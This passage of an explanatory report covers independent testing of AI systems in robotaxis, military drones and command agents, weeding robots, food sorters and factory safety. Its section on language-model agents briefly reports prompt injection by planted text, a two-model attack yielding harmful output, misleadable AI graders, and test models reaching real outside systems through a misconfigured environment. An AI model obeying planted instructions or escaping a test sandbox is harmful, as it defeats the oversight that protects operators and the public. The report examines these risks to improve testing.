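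It is unclear whether the UN rules would have revealed this problem. They require the maker to report performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk, but under guidance SAE has proposed, a problem would count only if the maker's analysis of its frequency and severity showed such a risk. An authority that relies on this analysis would learn of the problem with school buses only if the maker had already recognised how serious it was.

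A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed another gap. Traffic lights went dark and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road, partly because so many of them sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once. Few of the maker's tests of a single car would have revealed this problem. The UN rules don't yet cover remote assistance, but the drafting group has listed it as future work. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that makers should have an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A French-style review of the control room might have covered how many requests its staff could handle in a power cut.

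Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was required to report a crash in San Francisco but left something out. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety case that ended with the car stopping would have missed the dragging, which was the worst part of the accident. The assessor would have had to ask what the car does after it stops, when somebody may be underneath it.

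Cruise staff met several authorities the following day. California's vehicle agency said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended with the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Lawyers whom the company hired to investigate found that its staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, that connection problems had probably interrupted it in some meetings, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The vehicle agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

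Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA, a punishable offence under the federal order on crash reporting. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. Weeks later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

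## Defence: testing inside the armed forces and by outside laboratories

The maker of a weapon mainly has to satisfy its customer, whereas the maker of a self-driving car has to satisfy an approval authority, its insurers and sometimes a court. A defence ministry typically writes the requirement for a weapon, pays for its development, tests it, reviews whether it is lawful and decides whether to use it. The AI Act excludes military systems, so no notified body checks them.

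Secrecy makes outside checks harder still, because a laboratory needs cleared staff and secure rooms before it can examine any images. The enemy also adapts. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to diagnostic software, but a tank crew that knows a drone is looking for it will use nets, mud and decoys. Results from a random sample predict later performance only if later cases resemble the test cases, and military testers can't count on that. They can have another unit try to fool the system, but this tests only the tricks that unit thinks of.

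### One drone through four stages

A hypothetical drone has software that marks armoured vehicles in its video. A crew on the ground looks at each mark and decides whether to send the location to the artillery.

The developmental test comes first and checks whether the drone meets its technical specification. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), this testing continues throughout development and covers components, subsystems, the integration of hardware and software, and compliance with the contract. Engineers run the drone's software on labelled video shot from different heights and angles and in different weather, and measure missed vehicles, false marks, location error and delay.

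They also check the software's confidence scores. If it gives a thousand marks a confidence of 90%, about 900 should be right. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that failed this check. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

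Good results at this stage can still mislead. Where real targets are rare, most of the software's marks may be wrong, as with the lung cancer program. For example, in a town with ten tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles, software that finds 90% of tanks and wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles would mark nine tanks and 50 civilian vehicles.

In the operational test, ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions, preferably against a unit playing the enemy. The testers measure whether the artillery gets a correct location in time, how often the drone breaks down and whether it survives jamming. They should also compare the crew alone, the software alone and the two together. The crew can do worse with the software than without it if its marks draw their attention away from vehicles the software has missed.

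How well the crew's trust matches the software's reliability is harder to measure. Suppose two crews each see 1,000 marks, of which 900 are on military vehicles and 100 on civilian ones:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, of 900 military vehicles | 880 | 810 |
| Approved, of 100 civilian vehicles | 20 | 90 |
| Approved, of all marks | 90% | 90% |

Crew B approves nine marks in ten whether they are right or wrong, so its checking adds nothing. Testers can't detect this from the overall approval rate. They need to know whether each mark is right and to include enough wrong ones in the test.

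The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) relies heavily on questionnaires. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes surveys as often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. That is probably true of frustration, but soldiers can say they distrust a system and still approve everything it proposes. Training can also make operators trust a system too much. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

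Operational tests are usually small because range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing, according to DOT&E. If no mark on the wrong vehicle reached the artillery in sixty missions, that result would still be consistent with an error rate of 5% per mission.

The legal weapons review comes next. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's members, including the UK and France, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. The reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. For the drone, they need to know how often it wrongly marks civilian vehicles in the places where the army plans to use it. The law sets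 no maximum for this error rate, and a favourable review doesn't make every attack lawful, since the commander must still judge each one. The reviewers normally work for the ministry and rarely publish their findings.

Finally, someone decides whether to field the drone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates this decision from testing and evaluation, because those who make it also weigh operational need, cost and schedule, and usually sit outside the test organisation. A poor test report therefore doesn't have to stop a system. The army could accept the drone but forbid its use in snow or over towns. For major American programmes, full-rate production can't legally begin until DOT&E has reported, but the report doesn't have to be favourable.

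### The American rules in 2026

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes an armed version of the drone as "semi-autonomous" if the crew chooses every target, and as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve an autonomous version before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions, mostly for defensive weapons under human supervision. Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and go through realistic tests. The directive bans no particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense (2023). According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart for approval decisions and a working group to oversee them, but no major new limits.

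The Department of Defense manual and the two guidebooks mentioned earlier cover the tests themselves. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks add the detail. The detailed methods are therefore mostly advice.

In 2026 the administration put speed first at the Defense Department, which it calls the Department of War. In his AI strategy of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", and listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to remove obstacles. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel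 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it.

The "any lawful use" clause also affects testing. In civil assessment, assessors decide what to test from the maker's intended purpose. A model that the military may use for anything lawful has no such limit on its purpose, so military testers have to set the scope of testing for each use.

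President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for both faster adoption and more test methods. It gave the department until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum also gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. If Congress provides the money, they must also plan a test range for it.

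The memorandum requires that no company be able to materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers directly, because a vendor could otherwise replace a model after it had been tested. But nobody outside the armed forces enforces the memorandum's requirements. As Nguyen and Horowitz point out, it places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

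### How independent an internal test office can be

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The army, navy and air force run most operational tests through their own test agencies, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and evaluates the results. It reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, so the officers in charge of a weapons programme can't order it to change its findings, although the defence secretary can shrink the office.

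Hegseth cut staff at the Pentagon's independent test office on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

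Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects a year later. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter from members of Congress gives a different figure, 126, for the period before the cut. In the four areas that oversee air, naval, land and space programmes, posts fell from 62 to 28. DOT&E also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons, according to GAO. Even so, the number of programmes per post in those areas rose from about four to six.

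Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that there was now a greater risk of weapons with undocumented shortfalls reaching soldiers. They have an interest in saying so, but other effects are easier to check. Hegseth's order interrupted a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's raw test data, and disrupted DOT&E's access to the data for about two months. The office also lost its senior executive deputy directors. According to GAO's slides, quoted in the letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), these officials had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

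Congress has pushed back by requiring the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. In their letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Donald Norcross and other members argue that Hegseth isn't meeting this requirement. A test office inside the ministry can be quite independent of the people who build a weapon, but it stays independent of the minister only while parliament protects its budget.

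Hiring an outside adviser doesn't guarantee a proper check, as Britain's Ministry of Defence learned after an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. A public review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had missed the danger when it wrote the aircraft's safety case, and that QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, had failed to examine the safety case properly. The ministry then set up the Military Aviation Authority, an internal regulator separate from those who buy and fly the aircraft.

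### The few results that anyone can read

By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. It said it did so to strengthen operational security, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog that has republished the reports. Officials worry about adversaries using AI to exploit decades of test data, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026). The worry is plausible, since details that are harmless separately can reveal a weakness when combined. But the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version, and the members of Congress argue that the public should be able to read it.

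Published results for military AI were already scarce, and most come from speeches, press releases and journalists. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven, the Pentagon's target-recognition system, correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Newer versions of Maven may do much better, but the public has no comparable figures for them.

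In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, on software that helps officers plan attacks. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, told Warrior Maven that all the hypotheses had proved true. According to the Air Force, 97% of the best software's plans in the third experiment were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. That comparison uses only the best of several products, chosen after the results were known, which favours the software, and the Air Force hasn't published the data behind it. After an earlier round, a general on the same project had said the software was much faster but not all its plans were viable.

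The Pentagon's research agency DARPA disclosed even less about its AI fighter pilot. Software flew a modified F-16 on 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, eventually in mock combat against another F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported that the software had broken no safety rules but declined to say which aircraft won.

### Faster fielding or thinner testing

In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth corrected and reissued guidance meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

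A calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose ten drones attack a base every week, the existing defence stops 40% of them, and a new jammer would stop 70%. During another six months of testing, 78 drones would get through that the jammer could have stopped. If the extra testing raised the jammer's success rate to 75%, the base would need three years to make up that loss, and by then the enemy would have changed its drones.

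The 70% figure is the weak point in the argument for speed. If nobody has tested the jammer against realistic attacks, it might stop only 30%, and the base would be better off with what it has. It might also disrupt friendly aircraft. A short, hard test of whether the new weapon beats the old one is worth a delay, but months of refinement often aren't. The argument for speed is also weaker for the target-recognition drone than for the jammer, because the drone's errors can kill civilians and the crew may never learn of them.

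GAO's auditors also want faster development, but by involving testers from the start. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes their audit, which also recommended testing in repeated rounds, using digital models and collecting users' feedback throughout. By August 2026 the department hadn't acted on any of the 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Congress. A growing number of weapons go through the "middle tier", a fast route for prototyping and fielding. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts. Its staff told GAO that the armed forces could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

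DOT&E itself now wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between the contractor's tests, developmental tests and operational tests. Sharing data saves time, and faults cost less to fix when found early. But the more an operational tester relies on the contractor's data, the less independent the verdict becomes. The tester should at least keep some images and trials that the contractor has never seen.

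### Britain and France

The UK's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for project teams, from research through to use. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their project and refer the most serious ones further up for approval. JSP 936 covers the people who work with a system as well as the software, and it does not replace the legal weapons review. It sets out how to manage AI but sets no pass mark for a system like the drone. The UK also uses more outside help than most countries, since QinetiQ runs many of the ministry's test ranges under a long-term contract.

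France's defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), checks whether equipment meets its specification, much as in an American developmental test. Expert units of the army, navy and air force then try it out with soldiers, sailors or aircrew. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. The ministry set up its own AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024.

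LNE is the obvious outside laboratory, since it belongs to the state but not to the defence ministry. It lists defence among the fields of its evaluations, and drones and surveillance cameras among the products it typically tests. It also takes part in INESIA, an evaluation institute under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. In its public account of its services, LNE names no military customer and gives no military result. The REPERE challenge of the early 2010s, which the DGA helped to fund, is an older example of such work. LNE compared programs that identified people in television broadcasts, and the scores appeared in scientific papers. The armed forces could use the same methods, and the test material was public enough for others to check the work.

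### What language-model agents add

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent is a program built around a language model that plans its own steps, calls other software and often keeps a memory. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues ask whether existing methods can provide this for command and control, the work of directing forces in an operation. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and found that these practices rest on eight assumptions that agents undermine.

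One assumption is that testers can sort cases into classes and try one from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit and also to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both would be classed as "reassign a unit", but the second leaves the attacking force exposed. Testers also normally choose the inputs, whereas an agent decides which databases and sensors to query. If it queries different ones in bad weather, the testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources changed the result. An enemy can also plant instructions in text the agent will read.

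Errors also accumulate. If the steps of a task were independent, an agent that got each of 20 steps right 98% of the time would complete only 67% of its runs without an error. But each step builds on the last, so testers have to run whole tasks repeatedly instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps. Memory makes testing harder too, because an agent that maintains the picture of a sea area passes its earlier guesses to the next watch along with the actual observations. As these accumulate, its behaviour may change even though its version number stays the same and nothing prompts a new test.

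Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't currently support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for command and control", but might support narrower ones:

| Claim | Possible test | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can do one stated job | Scenarios drawn from a declared mission | An enemy can create situations outside it |
| Its steps are sound, as well as its answer | Reviewers or rules check the recorded steps | Human review is slow |
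| It can't take forbidden actions | A separate program blocks them | Someone must be able to write the rule exactly |
| Its variation stays within known limits | Repeated runs with the same settings and memory | Memory in the field will differ |
| Several agents work safely together | Testers plant faults in the agents' messages | The test covers only the faults they plant |

Blocking forbidden actions looks the most promising approach for the worst cases. A rule that no agent may send a target to the artillery without a named officer's approval is easy to write and test, but it doesn't stop the officer from approving bad advice.

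Testing each agent separately isn't enough. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained harmful output 43% of the time, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment didn't involve a command system, but it shows that a pair of models can be unsafe even if each passes testing alone. Using a language model to grade an agent's steps saves labour, but these graders are easy to mislead. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised their false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use them to sort cases for human reviewers but not to certify anything.

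Testing can also be dangerous. The paper cites failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in their own evaluations in July 2026. In Anthropic's case, models that were supposed to attack simulated targets reached real outside systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anyone who tests an agent with access to military networks has to verify first that the test network is isolated.

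Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and secret programmes may already handle some of these problems. They also set aside whether a human can supervise such a system effectively, although armed forces rely on that supervision to justify using it. An officer who has to approve more proposals than anyone could check will end up like Crew B, even though the approval rate will look excellent. The paper suggests recording every rejection and the reason for it. Testers could also insert proposals they know to be wrong into an exercise run at the pace of a real operation, and count how many the officer rejects.

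## Agriculture and food: trials in fields and on processing lines

Farm machines are less secret than weapons, so outsiders can read far more about how they perform. But their tests are hard to repeat, because a maize seedling with four leaves soon has ten, and a weed pulled out by one robot can't be used to test the next. Testers get only one or two periods of a few weeks each year, and heavy rain can end testing early.

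A weeding trial can also fail because too few weeds grow. In northern France, researchers sowed beans in clusters so that a camera-guided hoe could weed between the clusters in each row. Few weeds came up, and the trial showed no trend in weed cover, according to slides published by FREDON (2026), a French plant health network. The trial could not be repeated until the next season.

### The ROSE Challenge

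The ROSE Challenge, a French competition for weeding robots, was meant to make field tests comparable. The government launched it as part of a plan to halve pesticide use. Machines could already hoe between crop rows, but weeding inside the row means working within centimetres of the crop. Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, who helped to run the protocol, describe it in *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (2021).

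LNE was the third party that organised the competition and had to treat all teams equally. The agricultural research institute INRAE co-organised it and provided four hectares at Montoldre in central France. Barbosa and Da Costa (2019), in *Désherbage intra-rang*, list the four publicly funded teams:

| Team | Leader | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPBIP | IMS laboratory, Bordeaux | A camera-guided hoeing unit for one crop row |
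| PEAD | Xlim institute, Limoges | Autonomous hoeing |
| ROSEAU | SITIA, an engineering company | An autonomous weeding robot |
| WeedElec | A research unit of Irstea, Montpellier | High-voltage electricity |

Irstea led WeedElec and was also the original co-organiser. In 2020 it merged with INRA, a partner in both WeedElec and ROSEAU, to form INRAE. INRAE, which provided the fields, therefore had researchers in two of the four teams, which made LNE's independence more important.

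The crops were maize and beans. The organisers treated the soil with heat to kill wild weeds, then sowed mustard, chamomile, ryegrass and goosefoot as weeds, at 27 seeds per metre of crop row in 2020. They assigned plots to teams at random. Each plot was 46.5 metres long, with 10 metres for adjusting the robot, 10 for testing its weeding tool and 23 for the complete task, plus gaps between these sections.

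To test detection, every robot photographed the same plot, in random order and within a short time. Its software had to label each plant as crop or weed. People then labelled a random sample of 250 images, and the organisers calculated an error rate:

error rate = (missed plants + false detections + 2 × plants given the wrong type) / plants people labelled

Each team was scored on its own images, which is a weakness. If a camera's images are too blurry for the annotators to see a small weed, the system isn't penalised for missing it, so its score is too high. An X-ray program's sensitivity is overstated in the same way when testers measure it only on visible abnormalities.

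To test the weeding tool separately, the organisers put yellow plastic discs around the weeds and blue ones around the crop plants, so that a robot with poor plant recognition could still show that its blades worked. They left out the discs for the complete task.

Decisions, such as which day to weed and whether to attack a weed right beside a bean plant, were scored only as part of the complete task. Comparing the scores can still help to locate a fault. If a robot recognises 90% of the weeds and its tool destroys 90% of marked ones, it should destroy roughly 81% in the complete task. If it destroys only 60%, the cause may be its decisions or the coordination between its parts.

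### Scoring weeds and crop plants

Suppose two robots each weed 23 metres of a two-row maize plot, with 300 maize plants and 1,000 weeds:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeds removed | 850 (85%) | 700 (70%) |
| Weeds missed | 150 | 300 |
| Maize plants destroyed | 15 (5%) | 3 (1%) |

Robot A removes more weeds, but at this spacing it would destroy about 4,400 of the roughly 89,000 maize plants in a hectare, compared with 900 for robot B. Choosing between them means deciding how many weeds removed are worth the loss of one maize plant. The answer would be different for a grower of expensive vegetables.

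The crop loss rate is also uncertain. Losing 15 of 300 plants is consistent with a true rate of 3% to 8% if the losses are independent, but the plants are clustered in one plot, so the range is wider.

A robot's score also depends on when the weeds are counted. If 150 of the weeds that robot A uprooted take root again in damp soil, its score falls from 85% to 70%. The ROSE organisers counted again about three days after the robots' last pass. Future Farming's *Test weeding robots capable of removing majority of weeds* describes a test of two robots in which the evaluators counted the weeds visible above ground and didn't return to count again.

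Counting plants is tedious. Barbosa mentions up to 4,700 ryegrass stems in *Robotics and sensors at the Service of Ecophyto*. Two people counted independently, and if their counts differed by more than 10%, a third person decided.

### Results over several seasons

After two rehearsals in 2018 and 2019, ROSE had three official campaigns. The test conditions changed over this period, so a better score in a later year could come from a better robot or an easier plot. The 2019 tests took place in a warm September. In 2020 the pandemic ruled out May and June, so the organisers moved the tests to a cold October, when some plants were missing. Regnier and colleagues acknowledge that the weather made the results harder to interpret. The organisers had also changed the row spacing and the number of weeds since the rehearsals.

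BIPBIP won, according to *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, an announcement by LaBRI, a laboratory in the winning team. Neither the announcement nor the organisers' paper gives scores, so farmers can't learn from them how far ahead BIPBIP was or how it compared with the plot the organisers treated with herbicide.

The team presented its own detection results in 2019. One version of its software had a mean average precision, a score that combines precision and sensitivity, of 91% for beans and 94% for maize. A later version also located the stems, which a hoe must avoid. Stems were evidently harder to detect than leaves, with scores of only 75% for beans and 84% for maize. The later version also processed half as many images per second.

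ROSE led to a European competition, the Agri-food Competition for Robot Evaluation (ACRE), which held its first official round at Montoldre in June 2022. The second was in May 2023 at Cornaredo, near Milan, on different soil. Ten teams took part in the first and 11 in the second, according to CORDIS's *Metrological Evaluation and Testing of Robots in International CompetitionS*. ACRE added a navigation test in which the robot follows a straight plot, turns round, returns along the next one and then follows a plot that shifts sideways by 37.5 centimetres halfway along.

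Teams could also compete remotely by running their software on images from the field rounds. This partly solves the problem of plants changing, because the images stay the same. The organisers later published a set of labelled images as *The ACRE Crop-Weed Dataset* (2023). Developers can now train on those images, so an independent test needs new ones.

### Tests that companies can order

A company that missed the competitions can go to agrifoodTEF, the EU-funded test network. AgrifoodTEF's *Qualification of Intelligent Weeding Technologies* describes one of the network's services, which uses a test bench at Montoldre. The company brings its weeding machine for two to four weeks. The testers compare the type and position of the plants the machine identifies with the real ones, then check whether its tool reached the target. The company can use the results to improve its recognition software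 and tool control.

The bench is available all year, whatever the weather, so a maker can fix a fault in January and have the machine retested before spring. The maker still needs a field trial to learn how mud and wind affect the machine.

agrifoodTEF also tests software for growers. One product, AgroWizard, measures trees from images to help growers grade them. Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* reports that it processed up to 10,000 trees an hour, compared with a few hundred by hand. A further review, with 25 people from industry, research and government, covered ethical and legal issues such as who controls the data.

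The published account claims fewer human errors but doesn't give the software's own error rate, which a grower would need more than its speed. If the software misgraded 2% of the trees, it would make 200 mistakes an hour at full speed.

### Independent trials of farm machines

Public institutes also run their own trials. In Belgium, the Centre wallon de Recherches agronomiques (2023) reached similar conclusions for robots and for tools behind a tractor. Both controlled over 90% of the weeds between the rows but only 16–40% of those in the row, with crop losses of 5–10%.

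Swiss trials in 2022 and 2023 compared an AI-controlled weeder with a simpler hoe that uses a camera to follow the rows. *Comparing a camera-AI-controlled inter- and intrarow weeding system* (2025) reports that the AI weeder achieved nearly 90% weed control in the row but caused 25% crop damage. The simpler hoe did better overall in the row, with more than 75% weed control, about the same as herbicide. The AI weeder would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested it alone and counted only weeds, so a trial should include the cheaper machine that a farmer might buy instead.

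The German Agricultural Society (DLG) tests machines, including camera-guided equipment, for manufacturers who apply and pay, and publishes reports that name the product. A manufacturer can choose a full test or one limited to certain criteria, so buyers have to check what a DLG label covers. For example, a test of how closely a hoe follows the row doesn't measure how many weeds it kills.

Sprayers that treat only the plants a camera selects are usually marketed as saving chemicals. FREDON's slides give a reduction of 60–90%. But a sprayer also saves chemicals when it misses weeds, so a tester has to count the weeds that survive too. EU law requires regular inspections of sprayers in use, but the checklist consists of parts such as pumps, hoses and nozzles, so a sprayer could pass even if its camera no longer recognised half the weeds.

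### What one field says about another

Recognition software can do much worse away from the fields where its developers collected their images. Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues tested weed detection on seven public image collections, including ACRE's, in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026). Detectors scored an average of 0.603 out of 1 on the collection they were trained on, but 0.148 on the others. Training on all seven together improved results on several of them but didn't remove the problem.

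A farmer who moves a robot to the next region might see a smaller drop, because some of the lost points may come from differences in the collections' cameras, crops and labelling rules, not just their location. But the 0.603 is probably too optimistic. Zdraveska and colleagues split the images in five of the collections at random, which may have put pictures from the same field in both the training and test sets.

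A Chinese team developing *TS-MAMP*, a weeding robot built partly from used electric-car components, took 675 pictures of pak choi and weeds in Lu'an, Anhui Province, because public image collections didn't match local fields. *TS-MAMP* (2026) describes a final test on 67 of these pictures. All the pictures show pak choi with three to five leaves, so a good score would be little evidence of performance in the same field after two more weeks of growth.

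Seasons and soils affect how well the tools work as well. In dry, weedy sugar beet fields in 2024, two hoeing robots removed up to 80% of the weeds in the row, twice the best Walloon result. The robots, crops and weather all differed, so the two results don't show which machine is better.

A test elsewhere can still help rule out a bad machine. If a hoe destroys a quarter of the crop in one region, its maker has to explain why it wouldn't do so in another. A good result needs a local check before the farmer relies on it. The Walloon researchers recommend adjusting the tools carefully and checking them on a small test area first. Farmers can do this in an hour on their own crop and soil, and repeat it when the crop has grown.

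### Driverless tractors

A weeding robot's mistakes mostly cost the farmer money, but a driverless tractor can kill workers kneeling between rows or children playing in the field, especially when tall crops hide them.

The main international standard for automated farm machines is ISO 18497. Its 2024 edition has separate parts on detecting obstacles, on the zones where machines may work autonomously and on checking that the safety measures work. An earlier draft defined a barrel-shaped test obstacle that a machine should detect reliably. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) showed a weakness in this test by training a neural network to find the barrel. It did so with a precision of 99.9% in row crops and 90.8% in grass, but it did not detect people standing in the picture.

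A barrel is a reasonable substitute for a person when testing older sensors, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, because it blocks the way as a person would. But a neural network may learn to recognise the barrel by its colour and shape. The assessor should therefore use many kinds of obstacle, including dummies that lie down or are half hidden by leaves, and keep some of them secret from the maker.

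Compliance with ISO 18497 is voluntary. In the EU, tractors need type approval, but the detailed rules are largely written for tractors with a driver. Field robots without a driver's seat generally come under machinery law, which the next section covers. The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, provides for a human supervisor who can receive information from an autonomous machine and stop it remotely.

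California's workplace safety rules are stricter. They require an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm machines, and in 2022 the state's safety standards board rejected a request from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor to change this requirement.

### Sorting and inspecting food

After the harvest, cameras inspect nuts, vegetables and grain on processing lines, and jets of air blow out the pieces that the software rejects. Suppose a sorter inspects a million almonds, of which 100 carry a sharp piece of shell. If it catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the good almonds, five dangerous almonds reach consumers and about 10,000 good ones end up in the reject bin. The processor sees the rejected almonds and knows what they cost, but doesn't see the five that got through, so it has an incentive to set the rejection threshold too leniently.

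A tester can measure how many defects a sorter misses by mixing marked defective pieces into the flow and counting how many it removes. Even if the sorter removes all 60 of 60 marked pieces, it could still be missing 5% of defects by the 3/n rule. The marked pieces also have to resemble real defects, because a clean chip of shell may be much easier to detect than one covered in almond dust.

Aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce, is harder to test for. A camera can only look for signs of it, and a laboratory normally has to grind up the nuts to measure it. Testers then can't run the same nuts through a second machine, a problem they also have with weeding robots. The poison is also spread very unevenly. A single one-gram almond containing 15 micrograms would put an otherwise clean one-kilogram bag at 15 micrograms per kilogram, above the EU limit of 10 for almonds sold to consumers,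 so a sorter could remove 99% of the contaminated nuts and still leave some bags over the limit.

EU hygiene law makes the food business responsible for identifying and controlling such hazards and verifying that the controls work. Official inspectors and the private certifiers that many supermarkets require check these procedures, but neither normally certifies the accuracy of the sorting software. Once the sorter is in use, complaints reveal some of the shell fragments it misses, but people don't notice a small dose of aflatoxin, so the processor has to keep sending samples to a laboratory.

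## Factories: AI in safety functions and quality inspection

Camera inspection, like that on the almond line, is part of "Industry 4.0". German researchers and officials introduced the term in 2011 for factories in which machines, sensors and planning software exchange data and adjust production largely by themselves. The 4.0 stands for a fourth industrial revolution, after steam power, electric assembly lines and computer-controlled machines.

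AI in a factory may protect people, for instance by stopping a robot when a worker comes close, or inspect parts, such as by rejecting a scratched panel. Both jobs may use the same kind of camera and neural network, but assessors treat them very differently. The robot can crush a worker's hand if the software fails to detect the worker, so the maker has to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. A missed scratch loses somebody money, and the buyer and supplier can agree on how many scratches are acceptable.

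Some quality inspections also protect people. A camera that checks grinding wheels for cracks before a machine spins them up would probably count as a safety component under the AI Act, because a cracked wheel can burst.

### How engineers rate a safety function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. For example, a robot arm may load a press in a cell that a worker enters several times an hour. The arm must stop when the worker comes within its reach.

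The engineers begin with a risk analysis, asking how badly the arm could injure the worker, how often the worker is near it and whether the worker could get out of the way. They use ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for machine controls, to convert the answers into a required performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. An arm that can permanently injure someone who is often nearby needs level d if that person could usually dodge it, and level e if not. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e at most one per ten million.

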